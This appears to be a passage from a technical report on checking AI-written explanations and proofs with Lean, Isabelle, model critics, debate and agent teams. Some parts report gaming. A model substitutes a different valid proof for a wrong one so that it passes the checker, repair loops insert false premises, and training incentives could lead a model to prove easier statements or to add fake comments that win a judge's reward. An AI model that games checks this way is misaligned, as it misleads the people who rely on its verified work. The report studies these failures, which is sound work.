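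The prover now accepts the explanation. The loop made the same kind of repair when it added "An infant is a type of baby" to the explanation about the crib, and that addition happened to be true. Testing the axioms for contradictions wouldn't help, because the two premises about whales are consistent with each other. The test would work only if the system also had trusted facts, such as that whales are mammals and no mammal is a fish.

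A valid argument for a false conclusion has at least one false premise. So if the answer is wrong and the translation is faithful, the loop can succeed only if at least one premise is false.

Detailed feedback makes a missing premise easier to find. Quan and colleagues tested their 2025 system with and without it on WorldTree's school science questions. With GPT-4o, 56 per cent of explanations passed within ten rounds when the feedback identified the failed proof step, and 17 per cent when it indicated only that the proof had failed. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 73 and 41 per cent. The content of the feedback clearly mattered here, although the test did not compare either kind of feedback with writing new explanations from scratch. These figures count completed proofs, which can still rely on false premises.

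In the 2024 tests of Explanation-Refiner, human readers found very few false statements in the explanations that passed. People had written the original explanations, presumably for answers that were mostly right, so when an explanation lacked a premise, a true one was usually available. The tests therefore give little evidence of what the loop would do with a wrong answer.

Added premises can account for nearly all the passes. When *VeriCoT* added premises, the share of explanations that passed rose from about 3 to 45 per cent on the logic puzzles, from 3 to 25 per cent in biomedicine and from under 1 to 15 per cent in tax law.

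### Proving the theorem without checking the argument

A model can also satisfy a checker without doing what the user asked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof used the wrong factorisation, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and the false claim that neither factor is ever negative. At *x* = 0, that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

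They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that would compile. It found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. That reliably showed the statement was true, but a reader could have wrongly concluded that the written proof was right too.

This happens because the acceptance test uses Lean to check whether the formal proof establishes the formal theorem, but nothing compares the formal proof with the English one. A faithful translation of a wrong proof will always fail, so the model can pass only by finding a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues also saw the model replace a correct proof with a different correct one.

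A much larger proof has a subtler mismatch. On 8 September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". The company published a paper in English and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that some intermediate results differ. One estimate in the paper controls a given number of a function's derivatives (its rates of change, the rates at which those change, and so on) using four more derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result uses five more, so it proves less. The Lean proof derives another estimate differently, and the resulting formula is hard to compare with the paper's.

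The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but not every estimate and argument that the paper gives to support it. A reader who relies on one of those estimates elsewhere still needs someone to check it. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. The post on Xena estimates that the main theorem is missing from the code in about 38 of these cases. For example, one paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

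Training could strengthen this incentive. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, training favours any proof that passes, even if it doesn't preserve the original argument. Lean blocks some tricks that work on a model judge. For example, Kenton and colleagues trained an author model that earned higher rewards by adding fake comments to its solutions, but Lean ignores comments. However, a model that also writes the formal statement can still earn the reward by proving something easier. An incentive to cheat doesn't always lead to cheating, and *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* found no systematic cheating in the two models it tested.

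### Measuring what a translation preserves

A proof can pass the checker without preserving the meaning of the original, so researchers have started to measure validity and faithfulness separately. In *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*, Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026) had models translate theorems and their proofs from English into Lean. Lean checked whether each result was valid. Language model judges then scored whether the formal theorem kept the original's logic, whether it kept the same mathematical objects and relations, and whether the code was clear and concise. The method is "reference-free" because it doesn't require a correct translation for comparison.

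The table gives results for ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems. In the first five rows, the system picked the best of 8 or 64 independent translations of each problem. In the last two, it revised translations over six rounds and kept a new version only if it scored higher. A translation gets full marks if Lean accepts it and every judge approves it on every score.

| Translator | Accepted by Lean (%) | Logic preserved (%) | Objects preserved (%) | Full marks (%) |
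|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover 7B, best of 8 | 43 | 57 | 84 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover 7B, best of 64 | 89 | 51 | 73 | 16 |
| Goedel-Prover 8B, best of 8 | 55 | 47 | 71 | 4 |
| Goedel-Prover 8B, best of 64 | 86 | 44 | 68 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, best of 8 | 16 | 97 | 99 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4, refined | 22 | 94 | 99 | 16 |
| Several small models, refined | 78 | 58 | 78 | 18 |

With more attempts, Lean accepted many more translations from the two small provers, but both scores for meaning fell. This is probably because the selection rule puts validity first, so a translation that Lean accepts beats almost any that it rejects. With 64 attempts, the system more often finds a translation that passes, and picks it over a more faithful one that fails.

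GPT-5.4, by contrast, nearly always preserved the meaning, according to the judges, but Lean accepted few of its translations. Ranking the models by pass rate alone would put the most faithful model last.

These scores for meaning are judgments by a model, GPT-4.1 mini, which also helped choose the translations. When a different model and one human expert did the scoring, the overall score still rose over the six rounds, though the separate scores didn't always. Full marks also require concise code, so a translation can score lower without changing the meaning. Both scores for meaning are defined for the theorem's statement, so a substituted proof like the one for the polynomial could still receive full marks.

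Language models can also make mistakes when they translate ordinary prose into formulas, and Isabelle can't detect a wrong if–then relation. People inspected samples of the formulas DeepSeek-V3 wrote for WorldTree in several versions of Quan and colleagues' Isabelle system. Between 11 and 23 per cent contained this error, depending on the version.

### How advocates of tools respond

Advocates accept that translation can fail, but argue that a system can expose most failures to someone able to judge them. One method is to translate the formal version back into words. For the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result might begin "for all whole numbers, including zero", which a mathematician would notice. Bastounis and colleagues object that translating back can change the meaning too. Someone still has to check that the new text matches the formal proof and that its reasoning matches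 the original. A language model might also hide errors by correcting them as it translates. A fixed program won't do this, but it writes sentences as crude as "Boy in side building".

Several models can also translate the same sentence independently, and a prover can test whether their formulas are equivalent. If one version of Fermat's theorem allowed zero and another didn't, the prover could find the case where they differ. If two models each mistranslate one sentence in ten, and their errors are independent, both will mistranslate only one in a hundred. But models often share training data and misread the same sentences, so the real rate would be higher.

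Another response is to show people the premises. *VeriCoT* lists each premise in ordinary words, so if an explanation depended on the sky being purple, a reader could reject it without understanding any formulas. The repair in the whale example helps in the same way, because it states a false assumption that the original sentence hid. The benefit depends on someone reading the list, which may be longer than necessary, since the judge model considered about a fifth of the common-knowledge premises unnecessary.

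Trusted definitions reduce how much people have to inspect. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains definitions that human experts have checked, so a theorem that uses only those can have a short statement that a specialist can read. Many subjects don't have such definitions yet. According to Xena, it takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

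A successful proof can be evidence that the statement is right. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The post argues that the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it, because an error in one of the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. This reasoning doesn't cover an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

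Bastounis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for doubt. They show that resolving ambiguities in mathematical English is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This means no translator can be right about every possible text, but one could still be right about most of the texts that people write.

### What experts had to check in the Yang–Mills proof

In 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts a Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. The committee withheld the proof while checking it and published its statements under the title *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

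Lean had already checked the logic, so the committee focused on what the formulas meant. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matched the informal account.

By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found a problem with OpenAI's formal theorem. They wrote that it was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory, just as proving that something is on the mat doesn't prove that the cat is. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

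In this review, Lean saved the committee a lot of work by checking every step of a long proof. But a proof assistant can't check whether a theorem is strong enough to support the claim people will make about it. The committee needed to know what conditions a theory must satisfy to count as Yang–Mills theory before it could write the missing tests.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. An honest account of a result includes who deserves credit for its ideas, which Lean can't check.

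Experts in the field are now building formal definitions for such work. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, March 2026) presents a Lean version of a much simpler theory, in which particles don't interact, and proves that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. Michael Douglas, who led the project, also sat on the Yang–Mills committee. If such definitions enter a trusted library, later reviewers won't have to check them again.

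### How well model critics cover the rest

Model critics can help close the translation gap because they can read both versions. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to compare passages of the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code. For each of two estimates, the model took just over three minutes to describe the differences and point to the relevant pages and lines. A person could check these pointers, and Bastounis and colleagues explain both differences in detail. However, their prompts named the passage and said that the researchers suspected a mistranslation, so the test doesn't show how many differences the model would find without that help, or how often it would report one that didn't exist.

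A critic can also reject the claim that everything in the sea is a fish, or point out that the explanation of the bridge leaves out the cause. It is much less clear that a critic can judge how good an explanation or argument is when experts find this difficult.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a judgement of this kind. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write AI safety research proposals, each answering a question a researcher might ask. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal with the higher score.

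The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even 60 per cent is only weak evidence that the model did better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50 per cent, although both were among the leading models on other tasks.

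The human figure is uncertain too. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues took a score at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair, so the two scores being compared could come from different people. Agreement was 83 per cent when the same person had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals had such a scorer. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers' agreement was 53 per cent. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal.

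Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different questions, and got 69 per cent of those 74 pairs right. If those pairs are among the same 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answers it. The models may therefore detect relevance but favour it too much over whether the research would work.

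Predicting which research will be worthwhile is probably much harder than noticing that an explanation has missed the point, so TASTE may understate how well critics judge ordinary explanations. It is a better measure of how well they judge explanations that involve forecasts or a choice between competing considerations, and these explanations are also among the hardest to encode for a tool.

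## What each approach costs, and systems that use both

An accurate check may still be too expensive to run on every explanation. Most of the work of using a domain tool comes at the start, when someone has to write the translation prompts, scene parts or law templates for a subject, and templates for physics don't work for tax law. After that, the cost grows in proportion to the number of explanations. Model critics need little setup and can review explanations on any subject, but every extra model or round uses more tokens.

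In a debate, reading is the part that grows fastest. If *n* models debate for *R* rounds, write *m* tokens per answer and reread the whole transcript each time, then together they read

*n*²*mR*(*R* − 1)/2

tokens of earlier answers. Doubling the number of models doubles the writing but quadruples this reading. Voters read only the question.

### A budget for 10,000 explanations

Suppose a company wants to check 10,000 explanations with a prover, with nine votes, or with three models debating for three rounds. The figures below rest on these assumptions:

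- Each question has 200 tokens and each answer 500.
- The voters and debaters answer the question themselves, and the system accepts an explanation if its answer matches theirs.
- The prover needs three calls to a language model, each reading 1,000 tokens and writing 500, and then a minute on one processor core.
- A million tokens cost $1 to read and $5 to write, and an hour on one core costs 5 cents.

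| | Prover | Nine votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 30,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Tokens read (millions) | 30 | 18 | 153 |
| Tokens written (millions) | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Core-hours for the prover | 167 | – | – |
| Running cost | $113 | $243 | $378 |

The debate processes 3.1 times as many tokens as the vote, close to the 3.4 times that Ferreira and colleagues measured. The prover is the cheapest to run, and it tests the reasoning, while the vote tests only the answer. But if the prover's translation system costs $20,000 to build, the company has to check about 750,000 explanations before the prover becomes cheaper than debate, and about 1.5 million before it becomes cheaper than voting.

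Repairing explanations also adds model calls. With GPT-4o, Quan and colleagues' 2025 system needed an average of 10 calls to refine an explanation of an everyday scene and 26 to refine one in school science. At the call size assumed here, the tokens for 10,000 explanations would cost $350 for everyday scenes and $910 for school science, so the prover would be more expensive than voting even without the cost of building it.

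Waiting time matters too. All nine votes can run at once, but each round of a debate has to wait for the one before.

### How errors grow in teams of agents

The budget treats each model call as a single answer, but agents that search the web or edit files take many turns, and an early mistake can affect everything they do later. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair.

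In the "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "decentralised" teams, the agents debated. A "centralised" team had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results, and a "hybrid" team had both a coordinator and discussion between agents. The table's failure ratio, calculated from the success rates, compares each team's failures with the single agent's.

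| Structure | Extra turns (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Failure ratio | Error growth in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 46.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 58 | 37.0 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 263 | 47.7 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 285 | 46.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 515 | 45.2 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. Although the figure for the independent teams is 17.2, they failed only 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the failure ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, a little higher than these averages imply. Once they accounted for other differences between the teams, error growth by itself did not significantly predict success. The independent teams didn't vote, so their figure isn't evidence against majority voting.

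The costs are clearer. For each token used, a single agent achieved about three times as many successes as a decentralised or centralised team, and five times as many as a hybrid one. (The paper says elsewhere that all the systems had the same token budget, so the number of turns may be a safer measure.)

Averages hide large differences between tasks. With a coordinator, the score on financial analysis rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because agents could study the news, company filings and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the score fell from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. One team used three agents to make an item. One looked up the recipe, one checked the inventory and one crafted the item, but only the crafting was needed. An explanation made of independent claims is probably easier to divide among critics than a derivation in which each line depends on the one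 before.

Teams of agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Similarly, the eager critic in the first section helped only the weaker author.

Coordinators were best at catching omissions, in which an agent overlooked something already established. These errors fell from 15.8–25.2 per cent to 8.3 per cent. Accumulated numerical errors fell much less, from 20.9–24.1 per cent to 18.3 per cent, and a code interpreter might have caught more of them.

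### Giving debaters different search tools

One way to combine the two approaches is to let debaters use tools, so they can bring in evidence that none of them had at the start. *Tool-MAD* does this for factual claims. One debater searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, with each search returning three documents.

In the first round, each model writes a query, reads the results, and explains whether they support the claim, refute it, or leave it open. In later rounds, it reads the other model's answer, can rewrite its query, and searches again. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the first searches returned only his runs batted in for single seasons. A later search for his career total returned 1,860, which settled the claim.

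After every round, a language model helps to score both answers. *Faithfulness* is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved documents support. For *answer relevance*, the model writes questions the answer could be responding to, and the system measures how similar they are to the original question. The debate ends if the debaters agree and both answers score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. If it hasn't ended after three rounds, a judge model decides, using the transcript and the average scores.

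The researchers tested different pairs of debaters, all based on GPT-4o mini, on 200 claims from each of four datasets. The table gives the percentage of claims judged correctly.

| Debaters' sources | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FaVIQ | AVeriTeC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Web and none | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Wikipedia and none | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
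| Web and web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Wikipedia and web | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

Giving both debaters the same source added about 11 points, and giving them different sources added about 8 more. Scores on individual datasets have a margin of error of about 6 points, but the pair with different sources scored highest on all four datasets.

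The experiment doesn't show that the models needed to debate, because no test gave both sources to one model, which might have done just as well by reading all the documents. The single agent in the comparison could search only the Wikipedia collection, and irrelevant or incomplete documents often misled it. It averaged 44.0 per cent, less than GPT-4o mini without any tools (47.0). The paper also gives no token counts, so readers can't tell how much computation the gain required.

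Some parts of the protocol mattered less than the choice of sources. Rewriting the queries added at most 2.5 points, and nothing on FaVIQ. Using the scores to decide when to continue added at most 4.5 points. On FEVER, accuracy rose until the third round and fell in the fourth. MADKE, an earlier system that collects its evidence once before the debate, averaged 68.0 per cent with GPT-4o mini, 3 points below the protocol. The gap was much larger with Llama 3.3 70B, where MADKE averaged 56.5 per cent and the protocol averaged 74.0.

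Sources can also disagree because they were written at different times. One claim about a police department in Fort Myers was labeled true in the dataset. The web search showed that the police chief had died since then, which made the claim false.

### Saving the expensive check for doubtful cases

A critic can also decide which cases need a tool. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verify Less, Evolve More* for machine learning research, where an agent proposes changes to a program and testing one change can require training a whole model. Their critic reads a description of the current program and the proposed change, then predicts whether the result will improve, stay the same or get worse. It makes 16 predictions. If at least 13 agree, the system accepts that prediction. Otherwise, it runs the experiment.

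On a benchmark of past proposals, this rule selected about 30 per cent of ideas for testing, which included about 70 per cent of the critic's errors. Suppose the critic is wrong about 300 of 1,000 ideas, which is close to its error rate on whether a change helps. Testing the 300 most doubtful ideas would catch 210 of these mistakes, compared with about 90 if the 300 were chosen at random. It would still miss the 90 mistakes among the other 700 ideas. The critic makes these mistakes confidently, so asking it for more predictions would probably not expose them.

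Bai and colleagues then used the critic to help train models that propose ideas, with a budget of 10,000 experiments for each model. When they tested every idea, the budget lasted for about 40 training steps. With the critic, only 36.3 per cent of ideas needed an experiment, so the budget lasted for about 110 steps. The extra training raised the smaller model's average score on a set of research tasks from 19.6 to 25.2, and the larger model's from 19.3 to 24.6.

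The saving counts only experiments, not the compute needed to run the critic 16 times per idea or the work of making the critic, which learned from about 26,500 examples that the researchers had already tested. Each training run saved around 18,000 experiments, so the critic reduces the total number of experiments only if people use it more than once. An off-the-shelf model would not need this training, but Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the right one of the three outcomes only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 and 63.3 per cent for two trained critics built on much smaller models.

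Using the same method to send doubtful explanations to a prover would waste money at the prices assumed earlier. Writing sixteen 500-token critiques for each of 10,000 explanations would cost about $510, while running the prover on all 10,000 would cost $113. The method makes sense when the check is a training run, a long simulation or an hour of an expert's time.

### Agent teams whose work a proof checker must accept

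In the largest systems that use both approaches, many models write and share the work, which counts as done only when a proof assistant accepts it. Anthropic used such a team to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in September 2026, and again in November with more agents. The company Axiom used one in October for the classification of finite simple groups.

| | Fermat, September | Fermat, November | Finite simple groups |
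|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Tokens written | 6 billion | 2 billion | – |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Direction during the work | A researcher | None | Axiom's staff |

In the September project, the agents split the theorem into smaller statements, proved them and combined the results. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. A platform called Prove2Me solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on and showed which statements were ready to work on (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

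For the November run, Anthropic replaced the platform with general tools. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in a database. They submitted their Lean proofs to a common store, where a grader checked them. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs exhausted the memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart, so Anthropic gave each of the 1,000 agents a separate virtual machine.

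Lean checked every step of the logic, which is essential in a project of this size. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the September proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects a faulty proof when an agent submits it, so the other agents don't build on it.

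People decided what to prove and did much of the preparation. In November, they gave the agents 60 statements, including the theorem itself, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas already proved in September. Because the second run started with this material, its lower token count can't be due entirely to a better model or a larger team.

Others can check the result, but doing so takes a lot of computing time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, compiled the September proof and confirmed that it passed. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library, on a machine with 96 cores. The proof's 13 million lines of Lean establish that the theorem is true, but few readers could learn from them why. Buzzard's own project, which has £1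 million over five years, aims partly to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes working from a harder source, about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. The agents started from a plan Axiom gave them, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. Most of the problems found in the published arguments were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious.

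The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says that a key claim in a 1986 proof was false, and that Axiom filled the gap with help from the group theorists Lyons and Solomon. Here a formal check found errors in explanations that experts had relied on for decades. Lean could show that a step did not follow, but agents and people had to work out whether the mistake was in the Lean translation or the original proof, and then find another argument.

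A team at Tsinghua University built this division of labour into its system, FormaTheoria, which 韩 (2026) describes in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. The system has formalised four theorems from the same classification. It adds an independent review to the Lean check, and if doubts remain, it stops and refers them to a person. Running separate tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times faster.

Lean can also be wrong. According to Xena, Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a proof assistant accept an invalid proof, and may have others. Checking an important proof with a second, separately written program reduces this risk.

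### Matching the check to the claim

A single explanation may need several checks. If an engineer reports that a bridge fell because rust had weakened a support, a code interpreter can recalculate the load, a simulation can test whether the bridge would have stood with a sound support, and a search can find the inspection records. A critic or another engineer still has to judge whether the report answers the question.

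| Claim | Check | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation is right | Code interpreter | Cheap, exact and easy to repeat | The script calculates the wrong thing |
| A conclusion follows from stated premises | Logic solver or proof assistant | Exposes missing steps that readers fill in | A mistranslation or false premise lets a bad argument pass |
| A long mathematical proof is right | Proof assistant, with experts reading the theorem and definitions | Nobody can read millions of lines | The formal theorem is weaker than the claim |
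| A program does what its author says | Running it on many inputs | Shows what the program does | The tests miss the input that fails |
| One event caused another in a physical scene | Physics engine, with and without the supposed cause | Tests the difference directly | The scene leaves out something important, such as air |
| A published fact is true | Search of two different sources | Supplies facts the model lacks | Pages are old, irrelevant or misread |
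| A costly experiment will succeed | Trained critic first, then the experiment if the critic is unsure | Saves experiments | Confident mistakes go untested |
| An answer is right, and no tool applies | Vote among different models | Needs no setting up and keeps errors more independent | Models share the error, and the reasoning goes unchecked |
| An explanation is plausible, relevant and complete | Critic from another developer, or an expert if much depends on it | A program can't encode these qualities | The critic shares the author's blind spots or trusts fluent prose |
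| The explanation shows how the model reached its answer | Rerunning the model on changed inputs, or inspecting its internals | Reading the text can't settle this | The changes tested miss the factor that mattered |
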